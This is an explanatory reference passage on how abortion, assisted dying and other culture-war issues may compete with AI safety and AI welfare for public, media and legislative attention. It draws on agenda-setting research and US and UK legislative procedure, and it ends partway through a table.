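# How bioethics and culture-war controversies affect political attention to AI

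## Political attention and the issues that compete for it

Political attention is the time and notice that the public, the media and legislators give to an issue. None of them can attend to everything at once, and the issues that a group is attending to at a given time make up its agenda. Political scientists use the term agenda-setting for the process that puts some issues on an agenda and leaves others off. Legislatures already had abortion, assisted dying, gender and immigration on their agendas when they took up artificial intelligence.

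A legislature's limited time is easy to measure. The US Senate sat for 202 days in 2025 and the House of Representatives for 169, according to the Congressional Record's *Interim Résumé of Congressional Activity* (2026). Members introduced 10,488 bills that year, and 69 public bills became law. The number of sitting days varies only modestly. The House of Representatives' *House Calendars* (2026) list between 166 and 193 legislative days for the first sessions of the five Congresses from 2017 to 2025. The question is whether an AI bill loses its place when senators spend a week on abortion or on transgender athletes.

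The time available for AI bills also depends on how many days party leaders choose to use. In early September 2026, House Speaker Mike Johnson cancelled two weeks of votes, which left four days of business before the November elections, according to The Pulse of NH's *Speaker Johnson, in reversal, cancels House votes* (2026). Some House Democrats asked Johnson to delay the break until members had passed AI safeguards, CBS News reported in *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026). The House went home anyway, McDaniel reported in *Despite calls for Congress to take action on AI* (2026). The cancellation took days from AI bills without giving them to any competing bill.

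### AI safety and AI welfare as political issues

AI safety is the prevention of serious harm from AI systems, including loss of human control over them. In September 2026, Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, planned to introduce a "kill switch" bill, whose name suggests a way to shut down an AI system. *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) mentioned the bill alongside a safety bill from Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and a call from Bernie Sanders, the Vermont independent, to ban superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human ability). None of the three proposals had a date for a vote.

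AI welfare is the question of whether AI systems have interests that matter morally and, if so, what people would owe them. In 2025, a Republican state representative in Ohio introduced House Bill 469, which would write a negative answer into state law by declaring AI systems nonsentient and barring them from legal personhood. This type of law is called an AI personhood ban.

A legislator can care about AI safety and think AI welfare is absurd, or take both seriously. The two concerns can also conflict, since an off switch that reassures people worried about losing control of an AI system might trouble someone who thinks the system has interests of its own.

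### Bioethics, culture wars and morality policy

A bioethics issue is a moral question that arises in medicine or the life sciences, such as embryo research, organ donation or assisted dying. A culture-war issue is a dispute over values and ways of life in which a person's position also marks their social or political camp. Green-Pedersen, Engeli and Larsen, in *How Religion Becomes Political or Unpolitical*, treat the American culture wars over abortion and same-sex marriage as conflicts about how much weight religious and secular values should have in politics. That account fits abortion better than immigration, which many Americans would also consider a culture-war issue.

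Scholars use the term "morality policy" for policy on questions that at least one side argues mainly as matters of right and wrong. A dispute over a casino qualifies if opponents call gambling a sin, even if the casino's backers talk about tax revenue. Because the label depends on how people argue, an issue can gain or lose it over time.

Bioethics issues and culture-war issues only partly overlap. Studlar and Burns, in *Toward the permissive society?*, followed five morality issues across 24 Western democracies: abortion, capital punishment, euthanasia, same-sex marriage, and assisted reproduction together with stem cell research. Capital punishment and same-sex marriage are usually not bioethics issues, but the other three are. Rules for allocating donated kidneys are a bioethics issue that rarely starts a culture war.

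AI welfare seems to fit morality policy more naturally than AI safety does, because it starts with the question of who or what counts morally, as arguments about embryos do. Advocates of AI safety more often talk about risk and control. But a safety bill would also become morality policy if enough sponsors or opponents argued about it in terms of good and evil.

### Public, media and legislative agendas

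Researchers measure the media agenda by counting news stories and the public agenda by asking people to name the country's most important problem. They can measure a legislature's agenda by counting hearings, bills or hours of debate.

In the founding study of agenda-setting research, Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw asked about a hundred residents of Chapel Hill, North Carolina, which issues mattered most in the 1968 presidential election. They compared the answers with the news coverage those residents were getting and found a close match. *Agenda Setting Theory*, a textbook chapter from Montgomery College, presents this as evidence that coverage shapes what people think about, though not what they conclude. A correlation alone cannot establish the direction of influence, and the chapter also describes the public and policymakers influencing the media. It also reports the criticism that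 grouping stories and answers into very broad categories inflates the correlations.

Salience is how important an issue is to people at a given moment. Attention is the coverage, conversation or legislative time an issue actually gets, and action is a vote, a law or a rule. An issue can rank high on one of these and low on another. By late September 2026, warnings about AI were prominent and senators had bills ready, yet the only measure Congress could plausibly pass before the elections was a fairly weak one on AI's cost to electricity customers, according to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026). Evidence that abortion pushed AI off the front pages would therefore not show that it prevented an AI law, and a full schedule of AI hearings would not show that a law was near.

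### How a bill gets time

In Congress, a bill normally goes first to a committee, a small group of members who specialize in its subject. Most bills never leave committee. According to the Congressional Record, members introduced 12,360 measures of all kinds in 2025, and committees reported 656 to the full chambers. A bill that leaves committee still needs time on the floor, where the whole chamber debates and votes, and both chambers must pass the same text.

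The Senate places few limits on debate, which lets a minority block a bill, a tactic called the filibuster. Democracy Docket's *Here’s the latest sign that Thune isn’t going to the mat* explains that the usual way around it is a motion to end debate, which needs 60 of the 100 senators. Republicans held 53 seats in 2026. A special procedure for budget bills needs only a simple majority, but Senate rules confine it to spending and taxes, which excludes most AI rules.

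Sponsors who cannot get floor time for their own bill try to attach it to another one. A provision attached to a bill about something else is called a rider, and the best place for one is a must-pass bill, which Congress feels it cannot let fail, such as the annual defense policy bill (NDAA). "The NDAA is the last train leaving the station in 2025," the tech lobbyist Adam Kovacevich said in Bloomberg Government's *Year-End Defense Bill Lures Lobbyists Looking to Hitch a Ride* (2025). *Fight over state-level AI rules heats up in Congress* (Everett, 2025) described one proposed rider, language from the White House and its allies to stop states from making their own AI rules. This would be preemption, in which federal law overrides state law.

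The president can then sign the bill or veto it, and Congress can override a veto only with a two-thirds vote in each chamber. Trump vetoed two bills in the 2025 session, and Congress overrode neither veto. Miller (2026) reported in *Balance of power latest* that Democrats won both chambers in the November 2026 midterms. With Trump still in office, the veto will therefore matter more from January 2027.

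Britain rations parliamentary time more openly. UK Parliament's *Arrangement of public business* (2022) sets out a House of Commons standing order that gives government business priority at every sitting, with stated exceptions. Opposition parties get 20 days a session, backbench debates get 35, and private members' bills, which come from members who are not ministers, get 13 Fridays. The Hansard Society calculates in *Why are Private Members' Bills debated on a Friday?* (2022) that those Fridays amount to 65 hours, at five hours each.

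Government bills also get a timetable in the Commons, and Parliament can carry them over from one session to the next. Private members' bills have neither advantage. The Institute for Government's *What has happened to the assisted dying bill?* describes how one ran out of time. Kim Leadbeater, a Labour backbencher, introduced a bill in October 2024 to let terminally ill adults in England and Wales seek help to die. The Commons backed it by 330 votes to 275 the next month and passed it in June 2025. Members of the House of Lords then tabled more than 1,200 amendments. The bill spent 14 days in committee there and fell when the session ended. Another Labour MP, Lauren Edwards, brought it back. *UK lawmakers vote down bill to allow assisted dying* (Pylas, 2026) reports that the Commons rejected it by 286 votes to 270 on 11 September 2026, with the government neutral.

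The assisted dying bill was argued over nationally for two years, yet it took up little of the government's own time in the Commons. A government AI bill would therefore have lost few hours of debate there. A backbencher's AI bill was at far greater risk of losing time, because it would have needed the same Fridays. The Lords added sitting days for the assisted dying bill, so part of the time it used there did not come from other business.

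### Displacement, attachment and no effect

One of the ways an older controversy can affect political attention to AI is displacement, in which a rise in attention to one issue causes a fall in attention to another. Formal models of competition between issues are meant to capture this effect. Causation is hard to show, because someone who blames a gender debate for a stalled AI bill has to show that legislators would otherwise have spent the time on the bill.

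Attachment means tying a new issue to an older controversy through the issue's wording, its sponsors or the bill that contains it. For example, an AI bill might include a clause about "woke" chatbots. Attachment can win the new issue allies and a place in a bill that is already advancing, but it can also give opponents a reason to vote no.

The remaining possibility is that these controversies have no effect on political attention to AI. Committees work at the same time, so a dispute over abortion in one need not slow an AI bill in another. The AI bill could still fail for unrelated reasons, such as industry opposition or disagreement among its sponsors.

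A Senate debate in the spring of 2026 had nothing to do with AI, but it shows how hard it can be to tell whether attaching a controversial issue to a bill helps the bill. The SAVE America Act would have required proof of citizenship to register to vote. President Trump wanted it to include a ban on transgender athletes in women's sports, and Republicans offered the ban as an amendment at a rare Saturday session. It won 49 votes to 41, short of the 60 it needed, as the Associated Press reported in *Senate blocks amendment on transgender athletes during weekend session on voting bill* (2026). John Fetterman, a Democrat who sometimes breaks with his party, complained of a "Christmas tree" with other things hung on it, according to Fox News' *GOP lawmakers push for passage of SAVE America Act during Senate debate*. Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, was still pleased because the votes had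 put Democrats in an uncomfortable position.

It is less clear whether the debate displaced other business. One reporter asked the Senate majority leader, John Thune, why the chamber was not working on a farm bill instead, and Democrats called the vote on athletes a waste of floor time. But the Senate was waiting for a deal on Homeland Security funding, and it stayed on the voting bill "partly because it lacks anything else to do," according to Fox News' *Democrats block GOP push to split DHS funding bill*. Five weeks after the debate began, once business with deadlines had arrived, including the renewal of a surveillance law, Republican leaders set the voting bill aside (Roll Call, *Future for voter ID bill unclear in Senate*, 2026).

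Trump had also said he would sign no other bill until the voting measure passed. A threat like that could delay an AI bill without taking up any floor time, so the delay would not show up in a count of debating hours.

The episode suggests that a culture-war fight displaces an AI bill only when the AI bill is ready and next in line. Otherwise, bills with deadlines may displace both. The last weeks of 2026 seemed to fit this pattern. With less than three weeks left, Politico's list of pressing business, quoted in *Congress Strains to Finish Lame-Duck Business* (Political Wire, 2026), included government funding, the defense and farm bills, college athletics and congressional stock trading, but no bill on AI, abortion or gender.

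### Partisan sorting and polarization

If AI becomes tied to a dispute on which the parties already disagree, their supporters may begin to disagree about AI too. In partisan sorting, supporters of each party come to hold their party's position on an issue. This can happen without changing overall opinion in the country, as in this invented example with 100 supporters of each party and a proposed AI rule. Support is scored as +1, opposition as −1 and no firm view as 0.

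| | Support | No firm view | Oppose | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Party A, before | 35 | 40 | 25 | +0.10 |
| Party B, before | 25 | 40 | 35 | −0.10 |
| Everyone, before | 60 | 80 | 60 | 0 |
| Party A, after | 55 | 40 | 5 | +0.50 |
| Party B, after | 5 | 40 | 55 | −0.50 |
| Everyone, after | 60 | 80 | 60 | 0 |

The rule is no more popular than before, and the middle is no smaller. But 25 of Party B's supporters used to agree with a Party B politician who backed the rule, and now only five do. The numbers would be the same whether 20 people in each party changed their minds or switched parties. A party cue, a signal from a party's leaders about which side of an issue its supporters belong on, would work by changing minds.

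Polarization is a widening distance between the positions of two groups. The parties in the table have polarized, since the gap between their averages grew from 0.2 to 1. Polarization can also occur without sorting. If supporters and opponents of the rule all hardened their views but nobody changed sides or parties, the two camps would be further apart, but the parties would be no better sorted.

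Scholars disagree about polarization partly because they define it differently. *Has the American Public Polarized?*, by the political scientist Morris Fiorina, defines it as the middle losing ground to the extremes, and finds no evidence that this has happened among Americans at large. Fiorina accepts that Americans are better sorted into parties by ideology than they were a generation ago, but says ordinary voters are much less sorted than politicians and activists. Alan Abramowitz disputed that last point in a reply, *America's Polarized Public* (The American Interest, 2013), noting that the correlation between party and ideology among all voters rose from 0.36 in 1972 to 0.66 in 2008.

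That is good evidence that sorting reached well beyond activists, but weaker evidence against Fiorina's claim about the middle. The correlation between party and opinion can rise without the middle shrinking, as it does in the invented table, from about 0.13 to 0.65.

Schmidt, Carmines and Sniderman (2025), in *The Political Dynamics of Partisan Polarization*, argue that the Republicans and Democrats who polarized did so across whole domains of policy, not one issue at a time. If they are right, voters may divide over the same AI bill differently depending on whether they group AI with business regulation or with gender and religion.

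## Whether attention to one issue displaces another

A fight over abortion can displace political attention to AI only if attention is so limited that giving more to one issue leaves less for others. Social scientists have studied this idea since the early 1970s. They disagree about how much competition from other issues contributes to an issue's loss of attention, and most of their evidence is about the public and the news media, with much less about legislatures.

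### Theories of how issues rise and fade

Anthony Downs (1972), in *Up and Down with Ecology*, argued that American attention to a domestic problem usually passes through five stages, which he called the issue-attention cycle:

1. In the pre-problem stage, a bad condition exists and may already alarm some experts, but the public has hardly noticed it.
2. In the stage of "alarmed discovery and euphoric enthusiasm," dramatic events wake the public up, and people expect a solution soon.
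3. People then realize how much a solution would cost, and that many of them benefit from the arrangements behind the problem.
4. Interest declines. Some people get discouraged, some feel threatened by the subject, and others get bored.
5. In the post-problem stage, the issue gets little attention apart from occasional revivals. Agencies and programs that the government set up during the period of enthusiasm usually survive.

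Rival issues play a small part in Downs's account. He noted that by the time one issue reaches the fourth stage, another is usually entering its second, and its novelty draws people away. But interest in the older issue was already falling because people had seen what solving it would require of them. Someone who saw interest in AI drop during a fight over abortion could therefore blame abortion for a decline that had begun earlier.

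Downs thought only some problems go through the cycle. These tend to hurt a minority, often less than 15 percent of the population, and to arise from arrangements that benefit a majority or a powerful minority. They are also not intrinsically exciting, or no longer so. AI may not meet these conditions. If most people feel exposed to its risks, or if new systems keep producing dramatic news, Downs's reasoning gives little reason to expect the public to get bored. He also observed that parts of a faded problem can become attached to a later one that dominates public debate, an early description of what this reference calls attachment.

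The sociologists Stephen Hilgartner and Charles Bosk gave competition a much larger role in *The Rise and Fall of Social Problems* (1988), which treated public attention as a scarce resource for which problems compete in "public arenas," such as the news media. Each arena has a carrying capacity, a limit on the number of issues it can hold at once. Because the arenas influence one another, success in one can lead to success in others. A problem also needs a steady supply of drama to stay in view. *The e-Rise and Fall of Social Problems* explains that this is difficult because advocates have to keep finding new ways to use current events without repeating themselves so much that the audience stops listening.

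Hilgartner and Bosk also ranked problems by the attention they get. *Celebrity status* quotes a summary of this ranking by Geels and Penna, in which a few problems become celebrities and most stay on the margins. Between them is a group, larger than the celebrities, that professionals, activists and interest groups keep alive. An issue that loses its celebrity can still have these specialists working on it. If abortion took AI safety out of the headlines, AI safety researchers and lobbyists would still be there, and so would the congressional staff they talk to.

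The political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones developed the theory of punctuated equilibrium to explain why policy in most areas barely changes for years and then changes a great deal at once. In *Positive and Negative Feedback in Politics*, they attribute the periods of little change to negative feedback, in which pressure in one direction produces pressure in the other, much as a thermostat turns on the heat when a room gets cold. During these periods, the committees, agencies, interest groups and experts who usually handle an area, together called a policy subsystem, make small adjustments that few outsiders notice.

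The bursts come from positive feedback. Leaders sense that the public is worried about something, such as the price of prescription drugs, and talk about it more. Their talk makes the public more worried, which encourages the leaders to continue. Baumgartner and Jones cite the creation of Medicare in 1965 as a change too large to have come from routine adjustment. *Essays on Policy Dynamics* traces both the bursts and the routine adjustment to the design of the same political institutions and to the limits on what decision-makers can take in.

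The theory implies that a rival issue would matter more at some times than at others. A policy subsystem could keep making minor AI rules during a national argument about gender, because that takes little public attention. A large AI law probably needs a burst of public attention, and a rival issue could interrupt the exchange between leaders and the public before that attention builds up. But Baumgartner and Jones do not explain how to predict when this will happen.

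### Zhu's zero-sum model

These theories do not quantify how much attention one issue takes from another. *Issue Competition and Attention Distraction* (Zhu, 1992) supplied a way to estimate it. Zhu argued that attention is zero-sum, so any issue's gain is a loss for others. A network newscast of the time had room for 12 to 15 stories, and the front page of the *New York Times* had room for about eight. Cable channels and newsletters were adding space for news, but their audiences had no more time to follow it. Even when pollsters let people name as many important problems as they liked, the average person named no more than four or five.

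Zhu also used Hilgartner and Bosk's idea of "surplus compassion," the concern people have left for others after dealing with their own problems. Concern for AI welfare would have to draw on that surplus, but worries about losing a job to AI would not.

The model describes how the share of people who are most concerned about a given issue changes from one period to the next:

ΔP(t) = b · Σ [M(t−1) × Qᵢ(t−1)] − c · Σ [Nᵢ(t−1) × P(t−1)]

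- P is the share of the public that names the main issue as the country's most important problem, and ΔP(t) is the change in that share between period t−1 and period t.
- M is the amount of news coverage of the main issue.
- Qᵢ is the share of the public that names a competing issue, i.
- Nᵢ is the amount of news coverage of that competing issue.
- Σ means adding up the results for all the competing issues.
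- b is the rate at which coverage of the main issue wins over people who were concerned about something else.
- c is the rate at which coverage of competing issues draws away people who were concerned about the main one.
- t−1 marks values from the period before, because news takes time to change minds.

The equation subtracts the people an issue loses from the people it gains. An issue with few followers has few to lose and many to gain, so the same amount of coverage helps it more than it would help a dominant issue.

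Zhu tested the model on the federal budget deficit, the Persian Gulf conflict and the economic recession over 48 weeks from June 1990 to April 1991. Zhu measured public concern with sixteen national polls and used linear interpolation to estimate it for the weeks between them. To measure coverage, Zhu and several coders counted stories on the front page of the *New York Times* and on the evening news of ABC, CBS and NBC. If the theory was right, coverage of each issue should have drawn people away from both of the others, so all six recruitment coefficients should have been positive.

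| Coverage of | People concerned about | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Deficit | War | +0.53 |
| War | Deficit | +0.47 |
| Deficit | Recession | −0.10 |
| War | Recession | −0.11 |
| Recession | Deficit | +0.05 (not significant) |
| Recession | War | about +0.2 (not significant) |

The deficit and the war competed for attention as expected. News about the war drew people away from the deficit after Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, and again as the American-led military buildup intensified. News about the deficit had the opposite effect around the government shutdown that October.

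News about the deficit or the war, however, made people more concerned about the recession. Zhu suggested this was because reporters often speculated about how the deficit and the war would affect the economy. Zhu called the pattern one-way attraction because one issue lost followers to the other. Later authors sometimes omit this finding. For example, Jang and Park (2017) write in *Redirecting the Focus of the Agenda* that Zhu found negative relationships among all three issues.

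Zhu concluded that competition was still the norm, because four of the six coefficients had the predicted sign. But only two of those four were statistically significant, and the two that contradicted the theory were also significant. The test covered only three issues, which accounted for about 40 percent of the public's answers. Zhu acknowledged this limitation and warned that a pattern in national totals might not exist among individuals. Another weakness is that most of the weekly opinion figures are estimates, because there were only 16 polls for 48 weeks.

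### An example with immigration, abortion and AI

An example with invented numbers shows what the model implies for AI. Suppose that news outlets run 100 stories a week, 50 on immigration, 30 on abortion and 20 on AI, and that 100 points of public attention divide in the same way. Let b and c both equal 0.004. In an ordinary week, AI coverage draws 0.004 × 20 × (50 + 30) = 6.4 points from the other two issues, and their coverage draws 0.004 × (50 + 30) × 20 = 6.4 points from AI, so the division of attention stays the same.

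Then the Supreme Court rules on abortion. That week outlets run 65 stories about abortion, 25 about immigration and 10 about AI. AI now gains only 0.004 × 10 × (50 + 30) = 3.2 points from its coverage and loses 0.004 × (25 + 65) × 20 = 7.2 points to the other two issues, which leaves it with 16 points.

| | Attention before | Stories in the week of the ruling | Attention after | Attention after, if abortion news also raises concern about AI |
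|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration | 50 | 25 | 40 | 40 |
| Abortion | 30 | 65 | 44 | 37.5 |
| AI | 20 | 10 | 16 | 22.5 |

Abortion gains 14 points, mostly from immigration, which loses ten. Immigration and AI each lose a fifth of what they had. AI's loss is temporary. If coverage returns to normal the next week, AI regains 1.6 points, and after four ordinary weeks it is only about half a point below its starting level. A single shock would do lasting damage to an AI bill only if the bill needed the public's attention in those few weeks.

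The last column adds one-way attraction. Suppose the ruling concerned chatbots that give advice about abortion, so stories about it kept mentioning AI. If this changed the coefficient for abortion coverage's pull on people concerned about AI from 0.004 to −0.001, AI would gain 2.5 points during the same abortion fight.

In both versions the points must add up to 100, so a gain for one issue has to come from the other two. Real people might instead stop thinking about health care, or might have had no political concerns before the ruling. The example shows how displacement would work if attention were zero-sum, but it is not evidence that attention is zero-sum.

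### The American public agenda from 1958 to 2020

Zhu later studied the question over a much longer period. In *Competition, Cooperation, and Coexistence*, Peng and Zhu (2022) compiled the Gallup polls from 1958 to 2020 that asked Americans to name the country's most important problem. They used dynamic conditional correlation, which estimates how the correlation between two series changes over time. Two issues compete if one tends to lose followers when the other gains them, cooperate if they tend to rise and fall together, and coexist if neither pattern appears.

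According to CCR's *Peng and Zhu (2022) Unleashed an Agenda-setting Theory 3.0*, Peng and Zhu found that competition prevailed over both cooperation and coexistence on the public agenda, and that the balance between competition and cooperation did not change over the six decades. This is surprising because the period began with three television networks and ended with social media.

Some of the competition between issues may come from the way pollsters ask the question. When people name a single most important problem, the shares must add up to 100 percent, so one share can rise only if another falls. If three equally volatile issues make up the whole agenda, the average correlation between pairs must be −0.5, even if people choose their answers at random. With 11 such issues, it must be −0.1.

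In *Look Over There. Where?*, Jokinsky, Lipsmeyer and colleagues use models that treat survey answers as parts of a whole, which suits this kind of data better. They asked a different question, whether groups of Americans move together or apart in their views of the most important problem. The groups reacted similarly to economic and international shocks, and there was evidence of polarization on only some issues. A recession or a war would thus probably draw attention from AI across much of the electorate, while a court ruling on abortion might have a less even effect.

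Peng and Zhu found that issues involving materialistic values, such as economic and physical security, were more likely to compete with each other, while issues involving postmaterialistic values, such as self-expression and quality of life, were more likely to cooperate. Abortion and gender seem to be postmaterialist issues. AI could be either, since people worry about it both as a threat to jobs and as a threat to human dignity. If they think of it mainly in terms of dignity, a culture-war fight might even increase attention to AI. This is a guess from the general pattern, because AI was hardly a public issue for most of the years they studied.

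Studies of online media have found that issues sometimes compete for attention and sometimes increase it for each other. *Interplay between Public Attention and Public Emotion toward Multiple Social Issues* (Peng, Sun and Wu, 2017) analyzed 265 million tweets on five issues and found both effects. How people felt about an issue affected which one occurred.

Jang and Park examined whether unlimited space online removes the competition for attention. They counted news articles, blog posts and tweets for four months after the *Sewol* ferry sank off South Korea in 2014, killing more than 300 people. The public blamed both the government, for a failed rescue, and the ferry's owner, Byung-eun Yu. As attention to Yu rose, attention to the government fell, both on social media and in outlets of all political leanings. Websites do not run out of room, so the limit is probably the audience's attention.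 But Yu and the government were both blamed for the same disaster, and two unrelated issues, such as abortion and AI, may affect each other less.

### Worry and attention during Covid

People can stop paying attention to a danger and still be just as worried about it. The "finite pool of worry" hypothesis holds that worry itself is limited, so people who become more worried about one threat become less worried about others. The Covid pandemic gave researchers an unusually good chance to test this, because they were already measuring worry about climate change when the pandemic suddenly caused enormous worry about something unrelated.

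Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of "finite pool of worry" and COVID-19 on UK climate change perceptions*, surveyed the same 1,858 British residents in April 2019 and again in June 2020, three months into lockdown. Answers to three of the four questions about how serious climate change was did not change significantly. On the fourth, about the seriousness for "you and your family," the average fell by 0.10 on a five-point scale. Respondents also became very slightly more convinced that climate change was real. When asked which was the bigger threat to the world's future, 55 percent chose climate change and 33 percent chose Covid.

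Attention changed much more. Evensen and colleagues found that, among about 124 million tweets from Britain, the share containing the word "climate" fell from 0.145 percent in the year before the pandemic to 0.064 percent between March and August 2020. Covid tweets made up only about 1.5 percent of the total, far too few to have halved climate's share just by increasing the number of tweets. In the United States, *Large-scale decrease in the social salience of climate change* (Spisak, State and colleagues, 2022) found an 80 percent drop in Facebook sharing of links about climate change in spring 2020. Sharing recovered briefly that autumn, during record wildfires and droughts, and then fell again.

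Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2023), in *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry*, measured both worry and attention in the United States, Italy and China. As people paid more attention to Covid and worried more about it, they paid less attention to climate change, but their worry about it rose too. Some people saw the two threats as related, but that did not fully explain the pattern. Another possibility is that fear of one thing makes people more fearful in general, which psychologists call affect generalization.

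The hypothesis has some support from other crises. Evensen and colleagues cite earlier research in which concern about climate change fell during the recession that began in 2008, but they suggest that by 2020 climate change had become a permanent worry for many people in Britain. *Climate Anxiety in Perspective* also cites evidence that armed conflicts reduce worry about climate change, but describes the findings overall as mixed. The British survey may have missed a drop in concern caused by the pandemic, because large climate protests between its two waves could have raised concern by about the same amount.

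If public concern about AI is like concern about climate change in 2020, a national argument about abortion or gender would lead people to read and post less about AI without making them less worried about it. Polls would then show steady support for AI rules even though people hardly discussed AI. If the concern is newer and less settled, as concern about climate change may have been in 2008, it could fade too.

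### Whether stories about extinction distract from AI's present harms

A similar dispute exists within AI politics. Critics of AI safety campaigns say that talk of human extinction draws attention away from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions, misinformation and lost jobs. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this claim in three online experiments with 10,800 people. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants; the second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons; and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

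Hoes and Gilardi assigned one group of participants to read five headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second group read five about AI's immediate harms, a third read five about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers took the headlines from real news stories and used ChatGPT to rewrite them in the style of the *New York Times*, so that differences in tone would not affect the results. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely the outcomes were in the next ten years, and how large their impact would be.

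Reading about existential risk made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. If attention to existential risk displaced concern about immediate harms, as critics claim, the reading should also have lowered people's ratings of those harms.

| Rating of immediate harms | Experiment | Scale | Effect of existential-risk headlines | Adjusted P-value |
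|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | First | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability | Third | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Impact | Second | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |
| Likelihood | Second | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |

A P-value is the probability of seeing a result at least this large if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted their P-values because they were testing many hypotheses. Six of the seven effects are positive. The negative one had a P-value just above the usual threshold of 0.05, and the effect did not reappear in the larger third experiment. Participants in every group rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones.

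*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* treats the study as evidence that concern about one AI risk usually accompanies concern about others. That fits what Sisco and colleagues found about climate change and Covid. But the experiments measured concern, and a person can give every danger the highest rating. An editor with one slot left on the front page has to choose between a story about extinction and one about biased hiring software. Participants also gave their ratings after seeing a single set of headlines, while the critics are worried about years of coverage.

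*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) accepts the study as evidence against distraction in individuals, but says the question remains open for institutions, including how they set agendas, distribute funding and direct regulators' attention. The review also cites an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential governance agendas can obscure documented harms.

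Philosophers have also questioned the critics' reasoning. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) challenges the claim that talk of existential risk distracts people by increasing hype and investment in AI. It suggests a simpler explanation, that ChatGPT increased investment and the faster development that followed made more people worry about existential risk. It accepts, however, that technology executives could distract from present harms by resisting regulation and offering to regulate themselves.

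The experiments tested whether one kind of worry about AI displaces another, so they are only indirect evidence about whether AI and abortion compete for attention. Hoes and Gilardi also asked some participants how important they found other societal issues, but the article focuses on the ratings of AI.

### From the public to the legislature

Zhu, Peng and Zhu, the Covid researchers, and Hoes and Gilardi all studied the public or the media. Legislatures have their own limits, including sitting time, and their members can ignore issues that voters care about or work on ones that voters have forgotten.

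Bevan and Jennings, in *Representation, Agendas and Institutions*, compared what the public called the most important problem with what American and British governments did between 1951 and 2003. Public priorities had more influence on the speeches of presidents and governments than on laws and budgets, which have to pass through more stages. If abortion replaced AI as voters' main concern, speeches would probably change first, and an AI bill's chances of passing might not change.

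Walgrave, Boydstun and colleagues (2017), in *The non-linear effect of information on political attention*, found that media storms, which are sudden surges of coverage of one subject, affect congressional hearings more than ordinary coverage does. This fits Baumgartner and Jones's picture of long quiet periods and short bursts. A culture-war fight that slightly reduces AI coverage may therefore have little effect on hearings, but one that keeps an AI story from growing into a media storm could have a large effect.

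The nearest evidence on competition between issues in Congress comes from a conference paper about energy and the environment. In *Clustered Policy Attention and Punctuated Equilibrium*, DeGolia (2014) compared the problems that the public named in Gallup polls with the subjects of congressional hearings. When more people named the environment, Congress tended to hold more hearings on the environment, health, welfare and science, and fewer on energy and defense. When more people named energy, Congress tended to hold more hearings on the economy, with a correlation of 0.49. DeGolia cautions that these correlations cannot establish causes. They suggest that public concern about one issue can accompany more attention to some subjects and less to others, and that the subjects alone are a poor guide to which will gain or lose attention.

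DeGolia's explanation is that legislators save effort by moving between issues they associate with each other. Someone who has learned enough to write a bill on air pollution is partly prepared to write one on water pollution. DeGolia adds that people are more likely to confuse a new issue with others because they have less information about it. By this reasoning, legislators who have spent months on a bill about children and social media may find it easy to take up chatbots, and may treat the two as the same problem.

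Legislators can also vote differently when the public is distracted. Kaplan, Spenkuch and Yuan (2025), in *Pandering in the Shadows*, studied natural disasters, which draw news coverage away from politics at times politicians don't choose. After a disaster, members of the House of Representatives became significantly more likely to take the positions of their special-interest donors. Balles, Matter and Stutzer (2024), in *Special Interest Groups Versus Voters and the Political Economics of Attention*, found a similar pattern in 666 House votes between 2005 and 2018. The more money representatives received from groups that disagreed with their constituents, the more likely they were to vote against those constituents, and the effect was stronger when other news distracted the public.

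A distraction could therefore weaken an AI bill that technology companies oppose, even if the vote happened on schedule. It is uncertain whether a culture-war fight would have this effect. An earthquake draws news coverage away from Congress, but a fight over abortion may bring Congress more coverage, and members might then expect voters to watch them more closely.

### Morality issues against technology issues

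No published study appears to have tested directly whether a morality issue crowds out a technology issue, either in public opinion or in a legislature. The closest work compares cultural issues with the economy. In *The business of the culture war* (2025), the economists Shakked Noy and Aakaash Rao ask why cultural conflict is so prominent in American politics. According to a summary from Northwestern Kellogg (2025), cable news emphasizes race, crime, gender and similar subjects, while campaign advertisements are overwhelmingly about jobs, health care and the economy.

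Noy and Rao attribute the difference to what cable channels and politicians are each trying to maximize. A channel wants the largest audience, and cultural coverage attracts people who would otherwise not watch the news. A politician gains twice as much from winning over an opponent's voter as from persuading someone to vote who would have stayed home, because the opponent also loses a vote. Noy and Rao estimate that if news outlets had the politicians' goal, the gap in content would shrink by 40 percent.

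They also found that where people had more exposure to cable news for reasons unrelated to their politics, they gave cultural issues more importance, and politicians responded with more cultural advertisements. This is good evidence that coverage can raise the priority of culture-war issues. It does not show which issues became a lower priority as a result, or that any legislature spent less time on them. AI could have been one of those issues, or it could have gained priority if cable channels covered it as a cultural subject.

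A direct test would need an event that suddenly drew attention to a morality issue and whose timing was unrelated to AI, such as an unexpected court ruling on abortion. Researchers could then check whether committees postponed AI hearings already scheduled and whether they later made up the time. Because committees can work on different issues at the same time, researchers would also need to separate members who work on both issues from those who work only on AI.

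## How legislatures ration their time

Even when a committee has studied AI and wants to act, other people decide whether its bill gets a debate, how long the debate lasts and how many amendments members can propose. A fight over abortion or assisted dying could displace an AI bill only if both need time from the same person or the same set of days.

### Who controls each stage

| Stage | US Congress | UK Parliament |
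|---|---|---|
| Committee agenda | The committee's chair chooses which bills to take up. | A bill normally reaches committee only after the chamber has debated it, so committees block few bills. |
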